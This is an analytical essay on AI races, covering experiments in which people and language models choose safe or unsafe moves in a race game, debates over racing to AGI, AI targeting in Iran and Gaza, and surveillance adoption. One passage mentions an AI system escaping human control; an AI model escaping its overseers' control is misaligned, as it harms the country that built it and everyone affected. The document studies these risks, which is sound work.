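In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a version of this race on people. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the decisions of 338. Each played a company racing another for "technological supremacy".

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Each earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the points.

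Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, in which case they lost everything they had earned in the race. The risk rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent risk.

The data supported neither of the two predictions the researchers had registered in advance. The first was that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but the share of Unsafe choices was 56 per cent in both groups. The second was that people's willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, would predict how they played, and it did not. The share of Unsafe choices was higher, at 64 per cent, in the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent. But the researchers added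 that group later, and South Africans made up 69 per cent of it, compared with 23 and 43 per cent of the other two. The difference was no longer statistically significant in an analysis that adjusted for nationality and other characteristics.

Even a tiny lead wins the prize, which helps explain why players choose Unsafe so often despite a maximum risk of 90 per cent. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always chooses Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe just once finishes half a step ahead and wins the 100 points, but faces a 10 per cent risk of a setback. On average, that player earns about 99 points and the opponent fewer than 9, whereas each would have earned 59 if both had always chosen Safe.

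Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that players tended to copy their opponent's previous choice. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. In another, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs of players, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance.

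The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and not significant (*p* = 0.113) in an otherwise identical analysis that left out the player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates went in the opposite direction, and those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. The experiment is therefore better evidence that one player's unsafe choices lead the other to choose Unsafe than that falling behind leads players to take risks.

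Every participant faced a rival under the same competitive rules, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. The participants were also playing for a few pounds and could not harm anyone else. Officials who must answer to colleagues, courts and voters might be more careful, or they might feel much more pressure to win.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

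These averages don't show how differently the models played. Most of the models kept to a narrow range of behaviour, while human players varied widely. Claude Opus 5 responded to risk far more sharply than people did, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. In the models tested with different instructions, describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very averse to them, raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

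In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano seemed to take more risks when it fell behind. It chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading. When the instructions described a risk-taking executive, the pattern reversed, to 50 per cent when last and 63 per cent when leading. Pham and colleagues suspected that careless players were simply more likely to be in the lead, since each Unsafe choice moves a player further. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five, rather than showing the steady rise that the Armstrong model might lead one to expect. This is not a clean test, because the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players.

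It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail on another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and the expected payoff 17 per cent. The seven models may have done better. Even so, their choices are weak evidence of how a government would behave. They mainly show how much a model's apparent caution depends on its instructions.

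### Which game states are playing

Supporters of racing usually mean a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at least as capable as the best humans in every intellectual field. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, have argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do.

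Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the reasoning behind this view before arguing against it. It rests on four assumptions:

1. AGI is feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls it first will be able to dominate everyone else.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who that is.
4. Some other country is racing or soon will be.

On these assumptions, the choice between racing and holding back is a prisoner's dilemma. In the example given, a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both states hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone.

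Supporters of racing can accept that AGI is dangerous. They can argue that safety research needs advanced systems to study, and perhaps to do some of the research, so slowing down would delay progress on safety too. They may also expect AI to speed up its own development, which could quickly turn a small lead into an overwhelming one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing is in no state's interest, including the likely winner's. A system that escapes human control would harm the country that built it too. If rivals believe AGI will bring domination, they have a reason to go to war before anyone gets it. The two philosophers doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, and they think cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the benefits of racing at much less risk. They concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is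 certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and point out that a state's own conduct affects its opponent's.

On this view, states are in something closer to an assurance game. Suppose that racing alone carries some risk of a catastrophe worth 0. With the payoffs above, a risk of more than one in four would bring the value of racing alone below the 3 from mutual restraint. The exact figure means little, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intended only the order of their payoffs to matter, but the calculation shows two points of disagreement between the two sides: how likely racing is to end in disaster, and how bad it would be to lose ("enmity" in the Armstrong model). Someone who thinks a rival's victory would mean permanent tyranny puts enmity close to 1, and will accept much higher risks than someone who puts it at 0.2.

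None of the models can settle either question. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument also depends on the premise that racing makes states less careful. They support it by citing earlier work, including the paper by Armstrong and colleagues, which assumes a trade-off between speed and safety rather than showing that one exists. It is plausible that racing states would do less testing, since testing takes time, but the premise needs evidence from real projects.

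### Talk of a race

Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that talk of an AI race can help create one, a worry that Scharre shared. If a government speeds up because its rival talks of winning, the rival may take the speed-up as proof that it was right.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that AI companies also use the race with China as an argument against regulation. OpenAI, for example, argued that rules on using copyrighted material would damage America's chances. A company may sincerely believe this, but it would also save money if the government accepted the argument.

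The critique does not apply in a true prisoner's dilemma, as the air defence example showed. It is also weaker when leaders speak of a race because they have good evidence that a rival is hurrying, since keeping quiet would not slow the rival down.

There is little experimental evidence either way. Fernández Domingos and Han told all their participants that they were in a technological race, so the study could not compare them with people who had heard a different story. Pham and colleagues varied the story while keeping the rules the same, but their player was a language model, Qwen2.5-7B. It never chose Unsafe when the story was about technology, but did so up to about a third of the time with other stories. This suggests that framing alone can change choices, but the model failed a test of whether it understood the game, and its choices are weak evidence of how a government cabinet would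 act.

The critique is most persuasive when the situation is ambiguous and leaders judge it by what other leaders say. Han and colleagues acknowledged that rhetoric could strongly affect a race and that their model left it out.

### One prize or many adopters

AI adoption rarely has a single winner, though a race to develop AGI might. Several armies can use target-recognition software at once, and a police force loses nothing when another force buys the same cameras. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that nobody speaks of a GDP race because national wealth has no finishing line. They add that a country that comes second can catch up if AI does not bring domination.

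Late adopters can also copy. They can buy a system that others have already tested and learn from the first user's accidents. A small change to the simplified Han model, which Han and colleagues did not make themselves, shows how much this matters. Suppose that a safe player who finishes second still obtains a share *k* of the prize, and the unsafe winner gets the rest. Safe play then spreads when

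*p* > 1 − (1 + 2*k*)/((3 − 2*k*)*s*).

With *k* = 0, this is the original formula. In this model, competition undermines safety only to the extent that coming second is worse than coming first. With *s* at 1.5, the upper end of the band falls from 0.78 to 0.6 if the late player gets a quarter of the prize. If the late player gets half, the upper end falls to 0.33 and the band disappears, because unsafe play then spreads only where it is better for both players.

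The long version of the race is a better model of most adoption, because the benefits of AI usually arrive round by round. A hospital or an army that starts using AI a year late loses that year's benefits but can still get those of later years. It can also respond when rivals skip safety precautions, which is why conditional caution works in the long race.

Two other assumptions in these models are less realistic for adoption than for development. The first is that a disaster is final, but an army can often withdraw a faulty system and return to its old methods. The second is that precautions always slow a player down. The commissioners led by Schmidt thought operators would refuse to use unreliable systems, and if they were right, testing can speed up adoption.

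The models leave out some factors that make adoption more dangerous. More adopters mean more chances of an accident. Copying a rival's skills and organisation may also be harder than buying its software, which would keep *k* small. War can also turn the race back into a contest for a single prize, because a state that loses a short war may have no later rounds in which to catch up.

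## Whether AI gives militaries an advantage that rivals must match

Armed forces use AI for at least five kinds of work. Intelligence analysts use it to search drone video, satellite images and intercepted messages. Targeting staff use it to find and rank targets. Engineers build it into weapons so that the weapons can steer themselves. Supply officers use it to predict which parts will fail, and commanders use it to compare plans and coordinate units. If an army's enemy has better drone guidance, the army has a reason to improve its own guidance, but no new reason to let software choose its targets or plan its campaigns.

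Claims about military AI also tend to conflate speed, accuracy and military results. A system that proposes a hundred targets an hour is fast, but the targets may be wrong, and striking them may not help win the war. Rivals have to match AI only if it changes military results, yet most published figures measure speed.

### Guided drones in Ukraine

The clearest evidence of a military benefit comes from drones that use AI to steer the last stretch of their flight. A pilot steers an ordinary attack drone by radio and loses it if jamming cuts the link. With AI guidance, the pilot picks a target on the screen, and software locks onto its image and steers the drone the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that this raises the hit rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At those rates, a unit needs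 fewer than two guided drones for each hit, compared with five to ten ordinary ones.

This estimate covers accuracy and a battlefield result, but it did not come from a controlled trial, and people who build or fly such drones have reasons to praise them. The mechanism is plausible because jamming is a cheap defence and guidance makes it much less effective. Errors are harder to assess because when a drone locks onto the wrong vehicle, the evidence is usually destroyed with the drone.

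An army that faces such drones is under pressure to counter them, and one that relies on radio-controlled drones is under pressure to copy them. Russia has built them too, so Ukraine did not have the advantage to itself for long. But a person still picks the target in this use, so it supports the case for adopting guidance but provides little evidence about weapons that select targets for themselves.

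### Maven and the air war on Iran

Project Maven began as an American effort to have algorithms label objects in drone video. It grew into the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, which combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence and suggests targets to military planners. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons in Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

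Palantir, which sells Maven, makes the boldest claims about its speed. The company's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that preparing a thousand targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and took one person two weeks in 2026. That would cut working time at least 600-fold. The opinion article that relayed his claim, from the Kurdish outlet Rudaw, also cited a *Washington Post* report that Maven could process 5,000 targets a day once it included large language models, up from fewer than 100. Neither figure measures how many of the targets were correct.

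American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran (Defense One, *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers*, 2026). The *Washington Post* credited AI with part of this pace, according to Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). But General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that the first day was the culmination of months, and in some cases years, of planning against these targets (*The Washington Times*, 2026).

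Later counts from U.S. Central Command put the total at about 6,000 targets in the first 13 days (*Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days*, 2026) and more than 11,000 in the first 29 (*The First 29 Days*, 2026). Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, gave a total of 13,000 in 38 days.

Table 4. American strikes on Iran, 2026

| Days of the campaign | Total targets struck by the end | Average per day in the period |
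|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2–13 | 6,000 | about 420 |
| 14–29 | 11,000 | about 310 |
| 30–38 | 13,000 | about 220 |

The pace of strikes was highest on the first day, when planners could use a list they had spent months preparing, and it fell in every later period. The planners may have run short of worthwhile targets, aircraft or munitions. At 5,000 targets a day, Maven could have processed all 13,000 in less than three days, so the supply of proposed targets probably didn't limit the campaign. A force with slower software and the same bombers might have struck nearly as many targets.

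The strikes have achieved less militarily than their number would suggest. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The campaign might have gone worse without Maven, but it is a poor example of AI giving a military a decisive advantage over opponents who lack it.

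Evidence about Maven's accuracy is thin. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, examined Maven's early use in Somalia and found more civilian harm after the military introduced AI. The version for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), disputes advocates' claims that Maven made targeting more accurate. The timing alone does not show that AI caused the increase, because commanders may have changed how often or where they struck. But people who claim that AI targeting spares civilians also need evidence.

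### The school at Minab

The worst recorded error came on the first day of the war, when two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg reported that 123 children died. Other counts, which include adults, range from more than 150 to more than 170. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, but officials described it to Bloomberg. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, sets out the officials' account step by step.

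The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images showed that it had since been walled off from the compound and given separate entrances, and that it had a playground. An analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the school as a military site. Maven then used intelligence that contained this error.

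Officials also blamed cuts to the staff who worked on protecting civilians, and the order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to check targets. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, some officers expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks.

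These accounts don't show that AI chose the school by itself, and a planning team without AI could have made the same mistake using the same database. Maven mattered because it let a small staff handle more targets than they could check, and because some of them trusted it to check the targets for them.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's army used AI to produce targets on a large scale before the United States did so in Iran. Its Gospel system recommends buildings and other sites as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli armed forces, said in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and the machine could produce 100 a day. His figures, like Sankar's, measure output.

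Lavender, by contrast, identifies people. Six intelligence officers who had served in the war told the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. They also said that the army had checked a sample by hand and accepted an error rate of about 10 per cent. Abraham published their accounts in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* in April 2024. If that error rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked up to about 3,700 people.

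The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its systems were tools to help analysts. Outsiders cannot test the army's account or the officers' account, because the lists are secret. The officers' account is evidence that Lavender was fast and had a known error rate, but it does not show that the speed made Israel safer or ended the war sooner. Hamas had no comparable system, so Israel did not adopt Lavender to match a rival's AI.

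### When human approval becomes a delay

The usual case for automating military decisions is speed. If one side's machines decide in seconds while the other side waits for an officer's approval, the slower side may lose its ships or batteries before it acts, however good the officer's judgement. Scharre, in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, thought that people and machines together would make the best decisions, but he accepted that machines are faster and that each side might automate more just to keep up.

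Air defence is the strongest example for this argument. Suppose a missile flies one kilometre a second and a ship's radar detects it 20 kilometres away. If the ship's interceptor needs 12 seconds to launch and reach the missile at a safe distance, the crew has eight seconds to recognise the threat and fire. A crew that needs 15 seconds will fail every time. The decision is also fairly simple, because few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at that speed. Mistakes still happen. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries mistook a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 for missiles and shot them down, killing three aircrew.

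Even when a military needs to react faster than people can, engineers may not be able to build a machine that does so. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration wanted a largely automatic shield against ballistic missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative, because people could not react in time. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the project, for reasons Lindsay revisits in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. The software would have to rely on assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys that the enemy could make false on the day of an attack, and nobody could test it under realistic conditions. Military software usually becomes reliable through repairs in the field, and Parnas recalled programmers flying out to Navy ships by helicopter. A nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

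Target selection is different, because the time available depends mostly on the target. The school at Minab had been visible for years, and another hour of checking would have delayed the strike by an hour. A mobile missile launcher may drive away within minutes, so it allows less time for checking than a building but more than an incoming missile. An enemy's faster targeting software does not make a building harder to check. It may give commanders a reason to strike first, which is why they should prepare and check their target lists before a war.

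Human approval of targets mainly limits the number of strikes, and an army can raise that limit by assigning more people. If a proper check takes half an hour, 1,000 targets need 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 people. Checking all 37,000 names on the reported Lavender list would take 18,500 hours, which 100 officers could finish in under five weeks. Some targets would need far longer, and a commander who expects the enemy to scatter may not want to wait. But the technology doesn't require 20-second checks, which result from decisions about staff and priorities.

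When both sides automate, both can end up worse off, even where speed helps. Scharre compared this with financial markets, where computers that trade in milliseconds have contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices move too fast. No regulator has authority over states, so rival armies would have to agree on their own equivalent.

### Whether the first user keeps its lead

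How much a late adopter loses depends on how soon it can catch up. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, analysed this in terms of adoption capacity, meaning the money, skills and organisational flexibility an actor needs to use a new technology well. An innovation spreads quickly if each unit is cheap, if companies sell the underlying technology, and if it does not require an army to change its habits or hierarchy. Secrecy slows its spread, as does any threat it poses to the people in charge.

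Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its officers had built their careers on battleships and saw carriers mainly as a way to launch the battleships' spotter planes. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as floating airfields, which changed naval warfare. The Soviet Union later spent decades trying to master carrier operations and failed. Inventing a technology first therefore did not guarantee an advantage, and rivals who knew about it could not always copy it.

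Horowitz thought Maven in its early form would be easy to adopt, because software that sorts drone footage doesn't threaten pilots' jobs or status. He expected an air force led by fighter pilots to find swarms of cheap drones harder to adopt. He cited the US Navy's decision to buy a refuelling drone, which supports crewed aircraft, instead of an armed one that could have flown dangerous missions itself.

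He then described two possibilities. If military AI relies mostly on commercial technology, it will spread fast, many countries will have similar systems, and early users will struggle to keep a lead. If the most valuable systems, such as software that coordinates a whole battle, have no civilian counterpart, early users could keep their lead for much longer, and countries that adopted late would be at a serious disadvantage.

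Developments since 2018 fit parts of both. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* reported that Maven incorporated Claude, a commercial model whose developer was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. A rival may be able to obtain a comparable model, but would find it much harder to obtain American satellites, classified databases, and staff who have learned to use all of them together. A cautious army could probably adopt such a model quickly if it had to, provided it had kept up its data and training. Without those, buying software would not be enough to catch up.

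Horowitz expected governments to feel pressure to adopt AI whether it spreads slowly or quickly. If it spreads slowly, they will fear a lead they cannot close, and if it spreads quickly, they will feel they have to move fast to keep up. Satellites can photograph an aircraft carrier under construction, but nobody can count a rival's algorithms from outside, so officials will tend to assume the worst. The pressure to adopt can therefore be strong even where the advantage is small. Scharre gave the example of poison gas in the First World War, when fear of French progress helped push Germany to develop and use its own. Both sides then suffered from gas and gained little by using it.

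### Why electricity took decades to change war

A general-purpose technology has many uses across the economy, keeps improving, and works best when people change other things to suit it. Using electricity as a test case, Ding and Dafoe argue in *Engines of power* that such a technology strengthens armed forces in many small ways and raises the output of the factories that supply them, and that both effects take decades.

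Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. The British fleet had radio by 1900, but its network was still patchy in 1914, and Germany's air force did not have a full set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have used radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it, partly because captains disliked receiving orders from shore. Experts also guessed wrong about what would matter. Some expected electric rays that would destroy armies, while Bradley Fiske, a pioneer of naval electrification, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

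The Russian navy was the first to jam an enemy's radio in battle, against Japan in 1904. Russia could not turn this early success into a lasting lead because its electrical industry was weak. The country took until 1930 to generate as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910. Ding and Dafoe concluded that a general-purpose technology favours armies that can draw on a strong civilian industry. They argue that an army can buy a dynamo without being able to adopt electricity widely. They disagree with scholars who expect commercial AI to even out military power.

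Unlike electricity, the submarine had few uses outside war. The US Navy acquired its first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had large submarine fleets. Military AI probably includes both kinds of technology. Drone guidance resembles the submarine because it does one job, its benefit comes quickly, and rivals copy it within years. AI for supply, planning and administration is more like electricity.

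This suggests that whether the third premise holds depends on how AI is used. An army at war that ignores drone guidance may suffer for it within months. An army that spends two years testing planning software probably loses little, as long as its country's industry and skills keep pace. But electricity is only one case, and software can spread faster than wiring. Ding and Dafoe's pattern would be a poor guide if AI also sped up the kind of reorganisation that took armies so long with radio.

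### The data and judgement that war denies

Lindsay doubts that AI's success in business will carry over to combat. In his account, AI systems make predictions, meaning they fill in missing information, such as what an image shows or which word comes next, and they need plenty of reliable data to do it. People still have to decide what to predict and what to do about the answer, which he calls judgement. Companies have data and fairly clear goals because they operate under stable laws, standards and contracts. In war, the enemy hides, lies and changes its methods, and governments often disagree about what they are fighting for.

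Lindsay argues that war meets few of the eight conditions under which, according to the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, machine learning works best. These conditions include large sets of past examples, clear feedback, tolerance of error and a problem that does not change quickly. He points out that if AI makes fighting faster, it also makes the problem change faster, which makes AI less reliable. He expects AI to be most useful in logistics, personnel, medicine, administration and intelligence analysis, which have close civilian equivalents.

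Minab fits this account closely. A record written years earlier was out of date, the software had no way to detect this, and the officers who might have noticed were short of time. The wider war fits it too, because AI helped to find targets but could not predict whether bombing them would make Iran give in. Lindsay also expected opponents of automated forces to avoid set battles, prolong wars and attack elsewhere. Iran's attacks on tankers look much like this, although a weaker side would have good reason to act that way against any stronger air force.

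His doubts about combat uses now look too broad. He joked that war "at machine speed" would always be ten years away, yet the Pentagon used Maven throughout a campaign of 13,000 strikes. His theory can explain much of this, since working through a list of fixed sites is among the most bureaucratic tasks in war. Drone guidance is harder for his theory to explain, because it works amid smoke, jamming and deception. It may work there because the software only has to follow one object for a few seconds after a person has chosen it.

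### What Washington and Beijing have told their forces

In a January 2026 memorandum for the Department of War, Hegseth started seven projects without waiting for this evidence. The memorandum treats delay as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Each project has a single leader and monthly progress reports. One of them, GenAI.mil, gives commercial models to three million military and civilian staff, and another, Swarm Forge, tries out new ways of fighting with and against AI. A third, Agent Network, is to build AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

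Hegseth ordered officials to measure how fast the projects deploy AI, how much people use it, and what it does for the mission. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding, which gives commanders a reason to include AI whether or not it helps. The memorandum presents the United States as already ahead of its adversaries, and the accompanying press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, promises to "extend our lead". The haste is therefore meant to protect a lead rather than to catch up.

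Other parts of the American government have put more weight on control. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, the House and Senate armed services committees both included provisions in their 2026 defence bills that called for AI governance frameworks and teams to assess models. In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on AI security and a national security memorandum. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, read them as a more cautious turn, though faster adoption is still a stated aim of both documents.

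Chinese documents make similar claims about the value of being early. The 2017 national AI plan, which Horowitz quotes, called AI a "major strategic opportunity" and aimed to "build China's first mover advantage". China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon. Some Chinese scholars have imagined a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions. However, the 2017 plan covers the whole economy and also called for ethical norms and safety supervision. Published plans are weak evidence of what either army does, but each side can read the other's plans and find reasons in them to move faster.

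Hegseth's memorandum calls the contest an "AI arms race", a label Scharre rejected because spending on military AI was too low. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which also requires two countries of roughly comparable strength with closely connected foreign and defence policies. Scharre thought the United States and China arguably met those conditions. A traditional arms race, such as the one between the British and German navies before 1914, mainly wastes money. Scharre worried more that believing in a race would lead armies to cut testing short.

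### When testing costs an advantage

His main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under pressure to meet its schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 servicemen. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing they could. After another crash that December, the military grounded the aircraft for about 17 months, so skipping the tests may not have saved time.

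The Osprey's testing was cut short to meet a deadline, but the deadline came from a budget rather than a foreign rival, so the case is only indirect evidence that competition between states leads to less testing. Minab is more direct evidence because the pressure came from a war, though planners there skimped on checking targets rather than on testing software. Scharre also noted that militaries are used to accidents, which accounted for nearly a third of deaths among American service members between 2006 and 2020. A military that expects such losses may accept risky systems even without pressure from a rival.

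Whether testing is worth the delay depends on what a failure would cost. Let *b* be the benefit of having a system in service for one month and *d* the number of months that testing takes. Let *q* be the amount by which testing lowers the chance of a serious failure, and *L* the loss that such a failure would cause. Testing is worthwhile if

*qL* > *bd*.

For a guided drone in Ukraine, *b* is high, because soldiers need it now and the enemy may find a countermeasure within months. *L* is fairly low if the usual failure is a lost drone, and each flight is also a test with a quick result. Ukraine would lose a real advantage by running long trials. An error in software that proposes buildings to bomb can kill a school full of children, and officers may not learn of the error until afterwards. A country that chooses when to start the war also gains little from having such software a month sooner.

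A military can also lose an advantage by fielding unreliable systems. Horowitz expected operators to use AI only if it worked at least as well as what they already had, so fielding a system early doesn't help if they distrust it. An enemy can also look for weaknesses that testing would have found, for example by feeding the software false data. In 2019 the RAND Corporation reviewed the Pentagon's AI work at the request of Congress and found that the department's testing was "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". That judgement is old, but in his memorandum Hegseth treats testing and certification mainly as an area where officials must remove "blockers" to rapid fielding.

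The memorandum calls for user feedback "within days not years". That pace is sensible for GenAI.mil, where a bad answer usually wastes a few minutes, and for many drones. It is much riskier for Agent Network, yet Hegseth set the same expectations of speed for both. Checking also doesn't always have to be slow. According to a source who spoke to Bloomberg, after the Minab strike came to light, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers might have missed.

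## Why governments adopt AI surveillance

Many people who think rivalry makes military AI inevitable say the same of AI surveillance. An army that adopts AI too late may lose a war to one that adopted it sooner. A police force that doesn't scan faces has no obvious rival, so the argument applies to surveillance only if holding back harms governments in some other way. Whether it does depends on why they want to watch people.

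Intelligence agencies do have rivals. If one country uses AI to search intercepted messages faster, or to recognise foreign agents at its airports, other countries' secrets and agents become less safe. This contest has the same structure as the air defence example, but states can respond without copying their rivals. A state that loses agents to a rival's cameras may need better cover identities more than cameras of its own.

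Fear of crime and terrorism creates a different kind of pressure, which comes from victims, voters and detectives who want cases solved. Police in Leeds are no worse off when police in Lyon buy better software. But adoption could become something like a race if offenders moved to towns without cameras, because each town that installed them would push crime towards its neighbours.

Some governments also want to control their own populations. A government that fears protesters or dissidents has a reason to watch them even if no other country has AI.

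Researchers have to infer governments' motives from the timing of purchases, because the same cameras can serve all of these purposes and few officials admit to wanting political control. Most of the evidence concerns facial recognition. The software converts a face into a string of numbers and compares it with strings made from stored photographs. Live facial recognition compares people walking past a camera with a watchlist. A retrospective search compares an image of a suspect, perhaps from a shop's security camera, with a database of mugshots or driving licences. Both produce likely matches, which an officer should then check.

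### Protest and police purchases in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that Chinese police buy more facial recognition after local unrest. The four economists counted 9,267 protests, demands and threats in news reports from 2014 to 2020. They searched nearly three million government contracts and found 28,023 that public security agencies had signed with facial recognition firms. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit of government below the province) rose by one standard deviation in one quarter, police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next.

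Unrest and purchases could both have risen for some other reason, such as rapid local growth. The economists therefore looked at unrest that depended on the weather, since a thunderstorm can keep people off the streets but gives the police no obvious reason to order software. They predicted local unrest from 18 weather measures and whether unrest had broken out elsewhere in China that day. When predicted unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases later rose by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

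To test whether the technology reduced unrest, they estimated an equation of this form:

unrest = *a* × weather + *b* × AI + *c* × (weather × AI)

Protest weather is measured here by how much unrest the weather would lead one to expect. In prefectures where local police had already bought an average amount of facial recognition AI, a one-standard-deviation improvement in protest weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock of AI was one standard deviation higher, the same improvement raised unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter less. These estimates allow for lasting differences between places and for changes over time. Facial recognition cut the effect of weather by at least half where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone had no detectable effect.

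The main estimate is not quite statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, though two of the three versions with other controls are. The data also cover only the unrest that news outlets reported. But AI that banks, hospitals and schools bought made no detectable difference to unrest, which counts against the idea that places were calmer simply because their governments were more capable.

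The contracts also helped the suppliers. Firms that won their first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly 49 per cent, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Some of the new products were for commercial customers, and Beraja and colleagues think access to police data helped the firms develop them. They do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression.

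Local police in this study were reacting to events in their own areas rather than to a foreign rival. Rivalry could still become a factor later if other governments saw China's stronger AI firms as a threat and hurried to support their own.

### Surveillance technology for sale

Governments without a domestic AI industry can buy surveillance AI from abroad. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 export deals from 2008 to 2021, of which Chinese firms made 250 and American firms 215. Chinese exports of surveillance AI went disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies, but American exports and China's exports of other advanced technologies did not.

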